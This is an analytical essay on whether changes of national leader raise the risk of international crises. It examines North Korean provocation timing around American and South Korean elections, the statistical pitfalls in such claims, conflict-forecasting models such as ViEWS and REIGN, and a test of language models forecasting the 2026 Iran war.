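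This seems hard to apply to military action. A court would have to decide within days whether an air strike was a reckless parting gesture or a necessary response to a threat, and the president would have most of the relevant intelligence. A strict rule could also do harm. Rubin himself describes how Herbert Hoover refused to act on the banking crisis in his last weeks as president, leaving Franklin Roosevelt with fewer options.

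Recent presidents have taken or considered risky actions after an election. In November 2020, days after losing to Biden, Trump asked advisers about options for attacking Iran's main nuclear site, and they talked him out of it. American intelligence also suggested that China feared an American attack around that time. The danger in this case was that a rival would panic about an unpredictable government, rather than exploit a weak one. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart before the election and again in January to say that the United States was not going to attack.

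In November 2024, twelve days after Trump won the election, news broke that Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia. Within a week, Russia launched a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Vladimir Putin presented the strike as a response to the outgoing president's decision, though from the dates alone it would look like a rival testing the United States during a handover.

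Some outgoing presidents leave risky decisions to their successors. Obama left Trump to decide on a raid in Yemen, which American forces carried out nine days after Trump's inauguration. An American commando and a number of civilians died. Postponing a decision moves the risk past the handover, as does a foreign rival's choice to wait for the new president before acting. A forecaster who found more violence in the first weeks of new presidencies would need to rule out postponed decisions as the cause before blaming foreign governments.

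### Trump after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and commentators immediately began arguing about how weak Trump now was. *Welcome to Trump's Lame-Duck Era* (Cortellessa, 2026) reported that aides expected more staff to leave and the president to become more isolated. Piekney (2026), in *The President May Be All In. His Cabinet May Be Checking Out*, and a former CIA officer writing for The Steady State predicted that his cabinet would also become disloyal.

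Others thought Trump had lost little of his power over foreign policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Is a Lame Duck. But He’s Still in Charge*, Charles Kupchan points out that Trump had already sidestepped a resolution on the war in Iran that both houses had passed, and had waived sanctions on Russia that Congress had instructed him to impose. The Democrats don't have the votes to override a veto. Kupchan thinks a weakened Trump could be more dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Post-midterms Trump remains a striker* (2026) likewise takes two White House actions in late November as signs that he doesn't intend to behave like a lame duck.

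"The Lame-Duck Danger Zone", from The Steady State, makes two arguments. One is that Trump will take risks to secure a legacy, perhaps including another attempt to bring down the Iranian government from the air. Zeigler and colleagues studied this mechanism, but it didn't begin with the midterms. Trump has been in his final term since January 2025, and he went to war with Iran in February 2026, when his party still faced the midterms. He has since acknowledged that the war's effect on petrol prices hurt Republicans. With the midterms over, his party doesn't face another national election until 2028, so unpopular decisions carry less electoral risk for a while.

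The other argument is that Russia and China may hurry to act while Trump is in office. The Steady State suggests that Putin is confident Trump will not react to Russian provocations, and that Xi Jinping, who is 73, may see this presidency as his best opportunity to take Taiwan. If so, they would be acting because they like the president's policies, not because a lame duck is too weak to stop them, and they would have had the same reason to act before the midterms. They would also need to expect a tougher successor. Nobody yet knows who the next president will be, and according to Schub, uncertainty about the next leader can be a reason to wait.

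A Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 would be especially hard to interpret. The timing would fit the lame-duck theory, because 2027 falls in the middle of Trump's last two years, but China might have been preparing for that year whoever was in the White House. According to American intelligence, Xi has told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027. The director of the CIA was already describing that deadline in public in February 2023, when Biden was president and Trump's return was far from certain.

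## How to tell an elevated risk from a coincidence

A single Chinese attack in 2027 could not show whether lame-duck periods are dangerous, because one event cannot establish a rate. A rival that acts more often is easier to study. North Korea has tested weapons or clashed with its neighbours hundreds of times since the 1950s, and many analysts believe it times these acts to American and South Korean elections. Because North Korea cannot cause an American election, researchers can rule out reverse causation. Research on royal successions does the same by studying natural deaths.

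### The provocation window

Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examined 32 American presidential and midterm elections since 1956 in *North Korean Provocations Likely Around U.S. Presidential Election*. For each election, the study found the nearest North Korean provocation, before or after, and called the time between the two the "provocation window". It defined a provocation as a deliberate military action that breaches another country's sovereignty, causes injury or damage, or seriously violates international law. It counted a nuclear test and a brief exchange of fire at the border equally.

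The average window was 13 weeks under Kim Il-sung, 5.5 weeks under his son Kim Jong-il and 4.5 weeks under his grandson Kim Jong-un. The last figure leaves out the 2018 midterms, when North Korea had suspended missile tests during its diplomacy with Donald Trump. Including 2018 raises it to 10.5 weeks. Beyond Parallel warns that the sample for Kim Jong-un is small and that the study shows "correlation only".

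Even the narrowing is doubtful. In the Beyond Parallel table of individual elections, three of the 19 under Kim Il-sung (1956, 1958 and 1988) account for nearly 60% of the total gap. The median gap was 16 days under Kim Il-sung and 29 under Kim Jong-il, so by that measure the window widened. The 4.5-week figure averages presidential elections (48 days) and midterms (16 days) separately, then averages the two results, so one midterm counts as much as two presidential elections. A plain average of the three elections is 37 days, close to Kim Jong-il's 40.

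### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that provocations fall at random at a steady rate of *r* per week. From any date, the average wait until the next one is 1/*r* weeks, and the average time since the last one is the same. Someone who searches in both directions at once comes across provocations twice as fast, so the expected gap to the nearest one is

1/(2*r*).

With six provocations a year, *r* is 6/52. If their timing is unrelated to elections, the expected gap is 4.3 weeks, very close to the 4.5 weeks reported for Kim Jong-un.

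When provocations are more frequent, the expected gap around any date is shorter. Beyond Parallel lists a little over 70 provocations during Kim Jong-il's seventeen and a half years in power, or about four a year. At that rate, the formula gives an expected gap of about six weeks, and the observed average was 5.5 weeks. The study also notes a surprisingly short window of 8.4 days between 1965 and 1975, but it calls that period relatively hostile, which is enough to explain the short window.

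The rate has since varied widely. The main Beyond Parallel database has 6 entries for 2020, 8 for 2021, 51 for 2022, 29 for 2023, 72 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. A random date would be about 30 days from the nearest provocation at the 2020 rate, but only two and a half days at the 2024 rate.

The formula gives the wrong answer if provocations come in bursts. If six provocations a year are evenly spaced, the average date is 2.2 weeks from the nearest one, and if they fall at random, it is 4.3 weeks away. If all six happen in a single burst at the same time each year, the average rises to 13 weeks, because most dates fall in the long quiet period between bursts. North Korea does test in bursts. All six provocations of 2020 came between 2 March and 6 July.

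Analysts can calculate the effect of bunching from the actual dates. A random date in a quiet interval of *L* days is on average *L*/4 days from the nearer end, and long intervals contain more dates than short ones. The average distance is therefore the sum of the squared intervals divided by four times their total length. Beyond Parallel's lists contain 83 provocations between March 2012 and November 2017. For that rate, the simple formula gives an average distance of 13 days to the nearest provocation, but the actual intervals give 21.

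The three American elections in those years were on average 24 days from the nearest provocation, slightly further than a random date would have been. (This counts two missile launches in October 2016 that appear in Beyond Parallel's table of South Korean elections but not in its American one. Without them, the elections look further away still.)

### Moving the election dates

For any set of elections, a permutation test can help show whether provocations fall close to them by coincidence. The analyst keeps the provocation dates fixed, replaces each election date with a random one, and measures the average gap between the two. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often random dates fall as close to provocations as the real elections did. If they rarely do, coincidence is a poor explanation.

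The test replaces election dates with random dates and leaves the provocations where they are, which preserves their clustering. Each random date should come from the same year as the election it replaces, or the test will compare elections in years with many provocations to dates in years with few.

South Korean elections offer stronger evidence that North Korea times its provocations deliberately. Beyond Parallel's *DPRK Provocations Possible Around South Korean Elections* found that the average time between provocations and elections was about 10 weeks under Kim Il-sung, 11 weeks under Kim Jong-il and 6.5 days under Kim Jong-un. Before the May 2017 presidential election, it suggested that a provocation might come as early as two weeks before the vote. North Korea launched one missile ten days before the election and another five days after it.

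Lauren Cho, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that North Korea's weapons tests and South Korea's elections have overlapped "too consistently and too closely to be random noise". The table shows how well this claim holds for the eight national elections since Kim Jong-un took power. For each election, the last column gives the share of days that year that were at least as close to a provocation as election day was.

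| South Korean election | Days to nearest provocation | Share of days at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 2 | 4% |
| December 2012 | 7 | 12% |
| April 2016 | 2 | 29% |
| May 2017 | 5 | 47% |
| April 2020 | 1 | 5% |
| March 2022 | 4 | 62% |
| April 2024 | 8 | 93% |
| June 2025 | 12 | 77% |

The gaps are short, as Cho says, averaging about five days. But the four-day gap in March 2022 was not unusual, since most days that year were at least that close to a provocation. The last column averages 41%. If North Korea ignored elections, the average should be about 50%, and eight elections would produce an average of 41% or lower by chance roughly one time in five. This is weak evidence of targeting, and nearly all of it comes from 2012 and 2020.

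South Korea holds most of its parliamentary elections in April, close to Kim Il-sung's birthday on the 15th and soon after its annual military exercises with the United States. Either could prompt a missile test, so a test near an election may have nothing to do with the vote. North Korea's satellite launch in April 2012 came two days after an election, but it was meant to celebrate the centenary of Kim's birth two days later.

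Comparing April in election years with April in other years deals with this better than drawing random dates from the whole year, which does not account for it. In the eleven other years from 2013 to 2026, the nearest provocation to 12 April was typically ten days away. It was within two days in two of those years, compared with three of the four election years. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time. An eight-day limit includes all four election years and four of the others, which lowers that figure to about 5%, but picking the limit after seeing the gaps makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

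Provocations show no sign of being timed to American elections. For the seven elections from 2012 to 2024, an average of about 60% of days in the same year were at least as close to a provocation as election day was, so election day was a little further from one than a typical day. A third of all days in 2022, and about 41% in 2024, were within a day of some provocation, so the fact that each year's election fell one day from a missile launch is weak evidence of deliberate timing.

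### Provoking, waiting or neither

Some analysts expect North Korea to hold back until it knows who has won an American election, rather than target the election period. In October 2020, experts told The Korea Times (2020) that Kim would avoid major tests before the vote so as not to hurt Trump's chances. After Biden won, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested that North Korea might "wait and see" before its next move.

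The provocation window cannot distinguish between these theories because it doesn't record whether a provocation came before or after the election. A launch two weeks before an election produces the same gap as one two weeks after, but only the later one is consistent with waiting for the result. A better test would count provocations before and after the vote separately. If North Korea waits for the result, there should be unusually few provocations before the vote and unusually many after it.

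The record since 2012 is mixed. In 2012, North Korea did nothing on the list for almost seven months before the American election and launched a satellite 36 days after it. Around the 2016 and 2020 elections, it did nothing on the list from before the vote until after the inauguration, for 115 and 258 days. But it launched missiles in the days before and after the 2022 midterms. In 2024, it tested an intercontinental missile on 31 October and fired short-range missiles the day before the vote. It launched missiles twice more in the two weeks before Trump's inauguration.

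North Korea stayed quiet around the 2020 election, although the headline of Beyond Parallel's study had called provocations "likely". The text was more careful, predicting the usual pattern if North Korea abandoned its self-imposed moratorium. It suggested that if the pattern did not return, Kim might want to keep the moratorium or might be giving priority to internal matters. Those explanations are reasonable, but they meant that neither a launch nor the absence of one could have counted against the theory.

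*Let the Record Show* (2020), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, argues that domestic politics and weapons plans explain much of the timing of North Korea's provocations. North Korea announced in March 1993, early in Bill Clinton's presidency, that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had planned this the previous summer. It made no provocative moves for quite some time after George W. Bush took office. Its policy began to harden soon after Kim Jong-il had a stroke in August 2008, before the missile and nuclear tests in the spring of 2009 that looked like a challenge to Barack Obama. North Korea was preparing for its own succession and wanted to look strong.

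The 2016–17 transition provides direct but ambiguous evidence about North Korea's intentions. After the election, a senior North Korean diplomat told an American delegation that his government would take no action until Trump's team had announced its policy. North Korea resumed missile tests on 12 February 2017, before that announcement. According to 38 North, Kim had decided in 2016 to build a missile that could reach the United States, and the 2017 tests followed from that decision. If so, the election did not cause the programme, though North Korea may have delayed it for a few months.

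A change in the overall rate can also coincide with a transition without being caused by it. 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) cites a report that North Korea sharply reduced its missile launches in 2025, partly because it had grown more confident and felt less need for attention. Someone who considered only Trump's return to office might have attributed the decline to him.

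### How much of a term is a transition?

Many crises can also fall inside a window simply because the window is long. The eleven weeks between an American presidential election and the inauguration make up about 5% of a four-year term, and a president's first year makes up 25%. If crises were unrelated to transitions, we would expect about one in 20 to fall between the election and the inauguration, and five in 20 to fall in the first year.

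Random variation matters as well. Among 20 unrelated crises, eight or more would fall in first years by chance about 10% of the time. The probability drops below 5% only for nine or more, and nine out of 20 would mean that crises were almost two and a half times as frequent in first years as in other years.

If a president faces four crises in a four-year term and their dates are random, there is a 68% chance that at least one will fall in the first year. Most presidents will therefore have a first-year crisis that seems to support the idea that new presidents are tested early. The 1993 and 2001 terrorist attacks are examples. A list of such cases shows little unless someone has also counted the crises in the second, third and fourth years.

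The share of time that counts as a transition grows quickly when analysts combine windows. The last three months of a campaign, the lame-duck period and the first year of a presidency together cover more than a third of the four-year cycle.

### Windows that move

Cho says the window for North Korea's tests has widened to include campaigns, inaugurations and a new president's first trips abroad, but does not think the tests are moving closer to election day. This may describe North Korea's strategy correctly, but a wider window also makes it much easier to match a test to a political event.

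If six provocations a year occur at random, the chance that at least one falls within two weeks of a given date is 37%. If an analyst counts a provocation near an election, an inauguration or a first foreign visit, and these dates are far apart, the chance of at least one match rises to 75%. At the 2025 rate of 23 provocations a year, the chance is 83% even for a single date. Testing several windows also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten unrelated windows has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 40%, and an analyst who publishes only that result will appear to have found a real effect.

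CSIS's *Slow Boil*, published in early 2024, used a window that ran from 1 January of an American election year to the State of the Union address the following year, or about 14 of every 24 months. It reported that the average number of North Korean provocations in these windows was 375% higher under Kim Jong-un than under Kim Jong-il, and predicted more belligerence in 2024. But North Korea had increased its testing in general, and *Slow Boil* gives several reasons for this, including the development of new weapons, military exercises and the lack of diplomacy. Comparing election windows under two leaders cannot separate this general increase from an effect of elections.

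The relevant comparison is between election years and other years under the same leader. From 2012 to 2025, Beyond Parallel lists 174 provocations in the seven years with American national elections and 113 in the seven without. These totals give *Slow Boil* less support than they appear to, because about half the difference comes from 32 entries for balloons carrying rubbish into South Korea in 2024. Before 2022, election years had fewer provocations than the others, 51 against 61.

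An analyst has to fix the definition of the event in advance, as well as the dates, because different definitions can give opposite results. The total number of entries rose from 29 in 2023 to 72 in 2024, as *Slow Boil* had predicted, but the number labelled as missile provocations fell from 23 to 20. Other organizations count by different rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports at least 30 missile launches in 2024, and Cho gives 36 missile tests for 2023. Beyond Parallel's database has a single entry for 2 November 2022, when North Korea fired about 25 missiles.

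### How many cases are needed?

Wars and disputes between most rivals are much rarer than North Korean missile tests, so there is far less data to work with. Suppose that a rival dyad has a 2% chance of a dispute in an ordinary year and a 3% chance in a year with a new leader. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of dyad-years needed in each group (one dyad-year being one pair of states observed for one year) is approximately

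*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the number of disputes varies randomly. The researcher would expect about 76 disputes in the ordinary years and 114 in the years with a new leader.

If 100 rivalries were active at any time and a fifth of their dyad-years followed a change of leader, it would take 190 years to collect the 3,800 cases with a new leader. The Correlates of War data on disputes cover 199 years. This estimate is optimistic because it treats every dyad-year as independent. When the United States elects a new president, all its rivalries get a new leader at once, and a quarrel that lasts several years can produce a dispute every year.

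Detecting larger effects takes much less data. About 1,100 dyad-years in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, and about 290 to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. Rivals that fight often are therefore the most informative, though findings about them may not apply to others.

A rise in risk is harder to detect over a short window. If the same rise lasted only for the eleven weeks of a lame-duck period, a researcher would need about 18,000 such periods and as many ordinary eleven-week periods. The United States changes presidents every four or eight years, so its own history will never include enough transitions to test for this rise in a dyad with a 2% annual risk.

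A small study can mislead whether or not it finds an elevated risk. With 500 dyad-years in each group, a researcher would miss a true rise in risk from 2% to 3% about five times in six, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the risk is unchanged. The observed gap would have to be about two percentage points, twice the true size, to be statistically significant. A significant result from a small sample is therefore likely to exaggerate the effect, and forecasters should shrink the estimate before using it.

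### What a relative risk of 1.5 does to a forecast

A rise in the annual risk of a dispute from 2% to 3% is a relative risk of 1.5, which can be reported as a 50% increase or as one extra dispute per 100 dyad-years. The 50% sounds alarming, but a forecaster needs the base rate and the length of the window to interpret it. If the annual risk is 2% and only the eleven-week lame-duck period is more dangerous, the chance of a dispute in that period rises from about 0.4% to 0.6%, and the chance for the whole year rises to only 2.2%.

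Multiplying the probability by the relative risk also fails for common events, since 1.5 times 80% would be 120%. The forecaster should instead multiply the rate, then use the new rate to calculate the chance of at least one event. For North Korea at the 2020 rate, a relative risk of 1.5 raises the chance of a provocation within two weeks of an election from 37% to 50%, a substantial change. At the 2025 rate, it raises the chance from 83% to 93%, but a forecaster would have expected a launch even without considering the provocation window.

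On 29 October 2026, five days before the American midterms, North Korea fired what South Korea's military called an "unidentified projectile" (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea fires 'unidentified projectile' toward sea*). Beyond Parallel had listed 15 North Korean provocations that year by early July, a rate of about 30 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one provocation within five days either side of the vote was about 60% if North Korea was not targeting the election, and 74% if targeting made provocations 1.5 times as frequent. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should therefore have raised their probability of targeting to only about 55%.

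## How forecasting models handle changes of leader

American election dates are set years in advance, so someone forecasting North Korean missile launches only has to judge what will happen around them. Forecasters don't know when a coup or a dictator's death will happen, so they have to estimate both the chance that the leader will change and the chance that a crisis will follow if it does. The two are easy to confuse, which can lead a forecaster to treat a high risk of a coup as a high risk of war.

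The total probability of a crisis is a sum over both possibilities:

P(crisis) = P(change) × P(crisis if change) + P(no change) × P(crisis if no change).

Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of losing office in the next six months. The chance of an international crisis is 6% if she does and 4% if she stays. The total is

0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 4.2%.

If the chance of an international crisis is 6% when a leader falls and 4% when she stays, news of a plot that raises her chance of falling from 10% to 30% raises the total chance of a crisis only from 4.2% to 4.6%. Even an excellent coup forecast therefore adds little to a forecast of international crises, unless crises are much more likely after coups. If the chance of a crisis after a change of leader were 20%, the same news would raise the total from 5.6% to 8.8%.

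The 6% must cover only crises that begin after the change of leader. Otherwise, an attack that brings down a leader would count as a result of the leader's fall, as it would in Iran's case. The date of the change also matters, because a crisis has all six months of the forecast period to follow an inauguration on the first day, but only one month to follow a leader's fall at the end of the fifth.

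### Forecasting irregular changes

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, modelled the first of the two probabilities for the Political Instability Task Force, a research programme funded by the CIA. Using Archigos, they counted 45 irregular leadership changes from March 2001 to March 2014. Their monthly data covered up to 168 countries and about 26,000 country-months, so the base rate was about 0.17% per country-month. Over six months, that is about 1% per country, or one or two irregular changes worldwide.

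Military coups made up about 35% of the cases and mass protests another 38%. The category is broad enough to include the resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, in 2012 after protests against his government.

A standard duration model estimates how the chance of an event varies with the time since the last one, and assumes that every country is at risk. If some countries are not, the risk can seem to fall over time even though it hasn't changed in any country. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries have a 10% chance of a first coup each year and the other 80 have none. The overall rate in the first year is 2%. After ten years, about 7 of the 20 have still avoided a coup, so the rate among the 87 countries without one is 0.8%.

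Beger and colleagues used split-population models to avoid this problem. One equation uses slow-moving characteristics, such as wealth and repression, to estimate the probability that a country is at risk at all. Another uses mostly faster-changing data, such as the number of protests in news reports, to estimate the hazard, the chance of an irregular change in a given month if the country is at risk. The forecast is the product of the two. A country with an 80% chance of being at risk and a hazard of 1% a month has a 0.8% chance of an irregular change that month, or about 4.7% over six months at the same rate.

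Nobody can observe whether a country is immune, however. Beger and colleagues treated a country as at risk during the period leading up to an irregular change, and as immune if no change had occurred by the end of the data. A country whose first coup came a year after the data ended would have been wrongly treated as immune. They thought the error was probably small because irregular changes are rare.

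They built seven such models, each based on one theme, and combined them in an ensemble, a weighted average of their forecasts. They estimated the models on data through 2009 and set the weights by comparing forecasts with events from January 2010 to April 2012. A model received more weight if it was accurate and its forecasts differed from the others'. The contagion model, which uses unrest and repression in neighbouring countries, received 68% of the weight, and the internal conflict model received 29%.

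The model of leader characteristics, which includes leaders' time in office and how they came to power, had a weight of 0.6% in the combined forecast. If its forecast for a country had jumped from 2% to 50%, the combined forecast would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Three of the seven models, including the two with most of the weight, include how close a country is to an election, but the estimated effect was not statistically significant in any of them (p = 0.37 to 0.91).

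These results are only weak evidence that leaders and elections don't matter. With 45 events, most effects would be hard to detect, and the weighting gives less weight to a model that duplicates information available elsewhere. Beger and colleagues also note that statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a variable improves forecasts.

The test of the ensemble covered May 2012 to March 2014. Given one country-month with an irregular change of leader and one without, the ensemble assigned a higher probability to the one with the change 84% of the time. But the test period contained only eight country-months with a change, so one or two more could have altered this result noticeably. The ensemble classified 99.2% of country-months correctly, which is less than the 99.8% that always predicting "no change" would have achieved.

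### The forecasts for April to September 2014

Beger and colleagues delivered their forecasts on 8 May 2014, using data up to March. These are the five highest forecasts in a later version of the paper.

| Country | Forecast | What happened from April to September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28% | A president elected in May took office in June |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% | No irregular change |
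| Yemen | 10% | Rebels took the capital in September, but the president stayed in office |
| Egypt | 7% | A president elected in May took office in June |
| Thailand | 6% | The army seized power on 22 May |

The original forecast had ranked Thailand fourth, with a 9% chance of an irregular change of leader within six months. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014), published on the researchers' blog on the day of the coup, presented the forecast as a success: "So much for our inability to forecast (very rare) political events". A reader objected that a 9% forecast also meant a 91% chance of no irregular change. Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but this compares a six-month probability with a monthly one. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times as high, which is still a useful warning. The Constitutional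 Court had removed Thailand's prime minister the day before the researchers delivered the forecasts, but the model did not use that information.

The twenty highest probabilities in the later version add up to 1.17, so that version also predicts about one irregular change of leader among those countries. Thailand clearly had one. Libya, with a forecast of 3%, is harder to classify because it ended the summer with two rival governments.

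If Libya doesn't count, the Brier score for the twenty countries is 0.051. Giving each country the base rate of 1% would have scored slightly better, at 0.049, because the high forecasts for Ukraine and Bosnia raised the model's score by more than the forecast for Thailand lowered it. If Libya does count, the two scores are almost equal. A single six-month period is too short to judge whether the model was any good, but these results give no reason to prefer its probabilities to the base rate.

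The model was less accurate on timing. Protesters forced out Burkina Faso's president on 31 October 2014, a month after the forecast period ended, and the country was not in the top twenty. Burkina Faso then topped the list for the first half of 2015, at 5.8%, but its next irregular change came that September, when the presidential guard seized power for a week.

Yemen fell from 3rd to 33rd in the risk ranking for the first half of 2015, when its president resigned and fled the country. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traces the fall to changes in data and methods. Yemen ranked high only if the researchers left out data from the 1990s, used the previous year's models and kept a suspicious estimate of how many Yemenis were excluded from political power. The last recorded value was zero, but a computer program that filled in missing years had raised the estimate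 to about 20% of the population after 2011. The earlier warning about Yemen, which looks prescient, therefore depended partly on what was probably an error.

### REIGN and CoupCast

Archigos covers only past changes of leader, but a forecaster also needs to know what is scheduled. Curtis Bell created the Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance dataset, or REIGN, which records leaders' characteristics, their time in office, and past and upcoming elections month by month. The foundation One Earth Future published updates every month, and by April 2019 the dataset had more than 130,000 entries, each for one leader in one month. The foundation also used REIGN for CoupCast, which forecast the risk of coups, and used other data to forecast election violence.

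The election dates had to be corrected repeatedly by hand. One Earth Future's *Version Notes* for August 2021, for example, record that St Lucia's election took place on 26 July, whereas the dataset had listed the legal deadline of 12 October. A model using the old date would have placed the election eleven weeks too late.

Data collection stopped that year, according to *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)*, the documentation for an archived copy of the dataset. Researchers at the Cline Center still update a list of coups, but the list doesn't replace a calendar of elections or a record of who is in office.

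### ViEWS

ViEWS, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts organized violence up to three years ahead, mainly fighting that involves at least one government. Most such fighting is civil war, so the accuracy of ViEWS provides little evidence about whether foreign rivals exploit transitions.

An earlier version of ViEWS did use data on leaders. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 models to forecast conflict in African countries. One used data from REIGN on recent elections, coups and other changes of leader, and another used REIGN's predicted risk of a coup. For conflicts involving a government, the Brier score improved from 0.097 in the previous system to 0.075. But many other things had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data on leaders.

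Hegre and colleagues also removed each model in turn to measure how much the combined forecast worsened. For forecasts one and six months ahead, the most important models were a model based on conflict history and another that used all the available data. A model of social and economic conditions mattered most for forecasts three years ahead. They kept any model that did not clearly make the forecasts worse, so the inclusion of both REIGN models does not show that they helped much.

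The test may also understate the value of REIGN. The model that used all the data included REIGN's variables, so removing a specialized REIGN model did not remove the information. A better test would remove data on leaders and elections from every model, retrain them all and compare the forecasts for months close to a change of leader. An average over all months could easily hide a benefit in those months. At the average rate of turnover, the three months after each change of leader make up roughly 6% of all months. If data on leaders improved the Brier score by 0.02 in those months and had no effect in others, the overall score would improve by only about 0.001.

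*Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes a version of ViEWS that predicts the number of deaths. It has groups of variables for past conflict, political institutions, social and economic conditions, and topics in the news, but none for leaders or elections. Some of its models multiply the probability of any deaths by the number expected if there are any. This resembles summing over two branches, one where the leader changes and one where the leader stays, except that the branches here are violence and no violence. If there is a 20% chance of violence that would kill 50 people, the forecast is 10 deaths, because the branch without violence adds none.

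PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) lists ViEWS's inputs as past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. It doesn't mention leaders or elections, although the data on institutions may capture some of their effects. According to PRIO, ViEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. That is a good record, but repeating the previous year's list would probably get many of them right too. In ViEWS's 2020 forecasting competition, entrants had difficulty beating a forecast of no change from the last period.

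*The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls ViEWS the best open-source benchmark but gives an example of this dependence on the past. The ViEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 of the small squares on its map, but only 7 squares exceeded that level.

Iran was not among the ten countries for which ViEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026. Data on leaders would probably not have helped predict Iran's war that year, which began under a long-serving leader.

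The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025 2026 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that adapts ViEWS's methods to estimate the probability of limited and severe violence around elections up to two years ahead. The index is the probability of severe violence plus half the probability of limited violence, so a 10% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second give 0.25. This system handles the second branch directly, because it takes the election as given and estimates what will happen around it. But it forecasts violence inside the country, and its forecasts are yearly, so they can't show whether the danger is greatest before the vote, after it or when the winner takes office.

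The systems that ran in 2025–26 therefore give no good estimate of how much forecasts of conflict between states improve with data on leaders. ViEWS could have tested this for civil wars when it still used REIGN, but removing one model at a time was not enough to measure the improvement.

### Combining people and models

People can follow a dispute over an election before anyone has coded it as data. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), including Beger and Ward, tested a system that combined human and statistical forecasts. Over eight months, 1,085 users forecast 398 questions in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

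The hybrid system was more accurate than a group of people who had no statistical forecasts. In an experiment within the tournament, the researchers randomly assigned 547 participants to see only historical data, to see a model's forecasts as well, or to see both and be able to adjust the model. Skilled forecasters did better with access to the model's forecasts than with historical data alone.

But the benefit may not extend to changes of leader. The model's forecasts were available for only 177 questions, mostly ones with a long series of past values, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. Benjamin and colleagues also built special models for election results and leaders' resignations, but they report that their models for questions without such a series either covered very few questions or were not very accurate. The hybrid system therefore had to rely mainly on people to forecast political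 transitions. Language models, which can read the news, have since become the main candidates for automating these forecasts.

### Years and weeks

A model trained on country-years can miss a danger that lasts only a few weeks, even with unlimited data. Suppose that a country has a 2% annual risk of a dispute, and that the risk triples for eight weeks after a change of leader. Averaged over the year, the rate is

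(44 × 1 + 8 × 3) / 52 ≈ 1.3

times the usual one. The best possible annual model would estimate a relative risk of 1.3 and could not say when it applied. Spread evenly over the year, its forecast would give a 0.4% chance of a dispute in the eight weeks after the change, when the true figure is 0.9%, and would be slightly too high for the other 44 weeks.

An annual model also can't detect when a rival delays a challenge until after a handover in the same year, because the annual total stays the same. Transitions that span two calendar years cause another problem. The American lame-duck period of 2024–25 lasted 76 days, 57 of them in 2024. A model that dates the transition by the inauguration would place it in 2025 and count those 57 days as part of an ordinary year.

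Annual models can also look better than they are. When Beger and colleagues combined their monthly forecasts into annual ones, the chance of ranking a case with an irregular change above a case without one rose from 84% to 96% in the test period. But the annual test is easier, because a forecast for the right country and year gets full credit even if it put the change in the wrong month.

Monthly data help only if they arrive in time. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, report that in 2015 they issued a new six-month forecast every month, between five days and two weeks after the forecast period had begun. That delay matters little for a six-month forecast, but if a danger lasts only eight weeks, two weeks is a quarter of the time in which a warning could help.

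## Stress-testing AI forecasters on political transitions

Language models can read about a disputed succession on the day it begins. Researchers can check whether they then forecast sensibly with a stress test, which deliberately puts a forecaster in conditions where it is expected to fail. A change of leader is a good candidate because models learn from text that often repeats the idea that rivals test new leaders. A model might therefore raise its forecast at every handover, or miss the few that do increase the risk of a crisis.

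### Five models in the Iran war

In March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, researchers asked five language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5) to forecast the war from news reports. The war began after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorized how it went. Stronger models have come out since.

The researchers chose 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March, including the first Israeli and American strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the choice of a new supreme leader. For each point they collected the articles that 12 news outlets had published beforehand, from 158 for the first point to 1,787 for the last. They cut each article to 2,000 characters and dropped the oldest once the total reached 480,000 characters. They left in conflicting and repetitive reports because a real analyst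 would have to cope with both.

Every model received the same articles and gave a probability for each of 42 checkable questions, three to five per point. The models also answered five open questions at every point, such as whether the conflict would become a global war, but the researchers did not score those answers. They asked each question once, so they could not tell how much a model's answer would vary from one attempt to the next.

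The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred before they wrote up the results, at least a week later. The score was one minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always said 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Qwen and Gemini.

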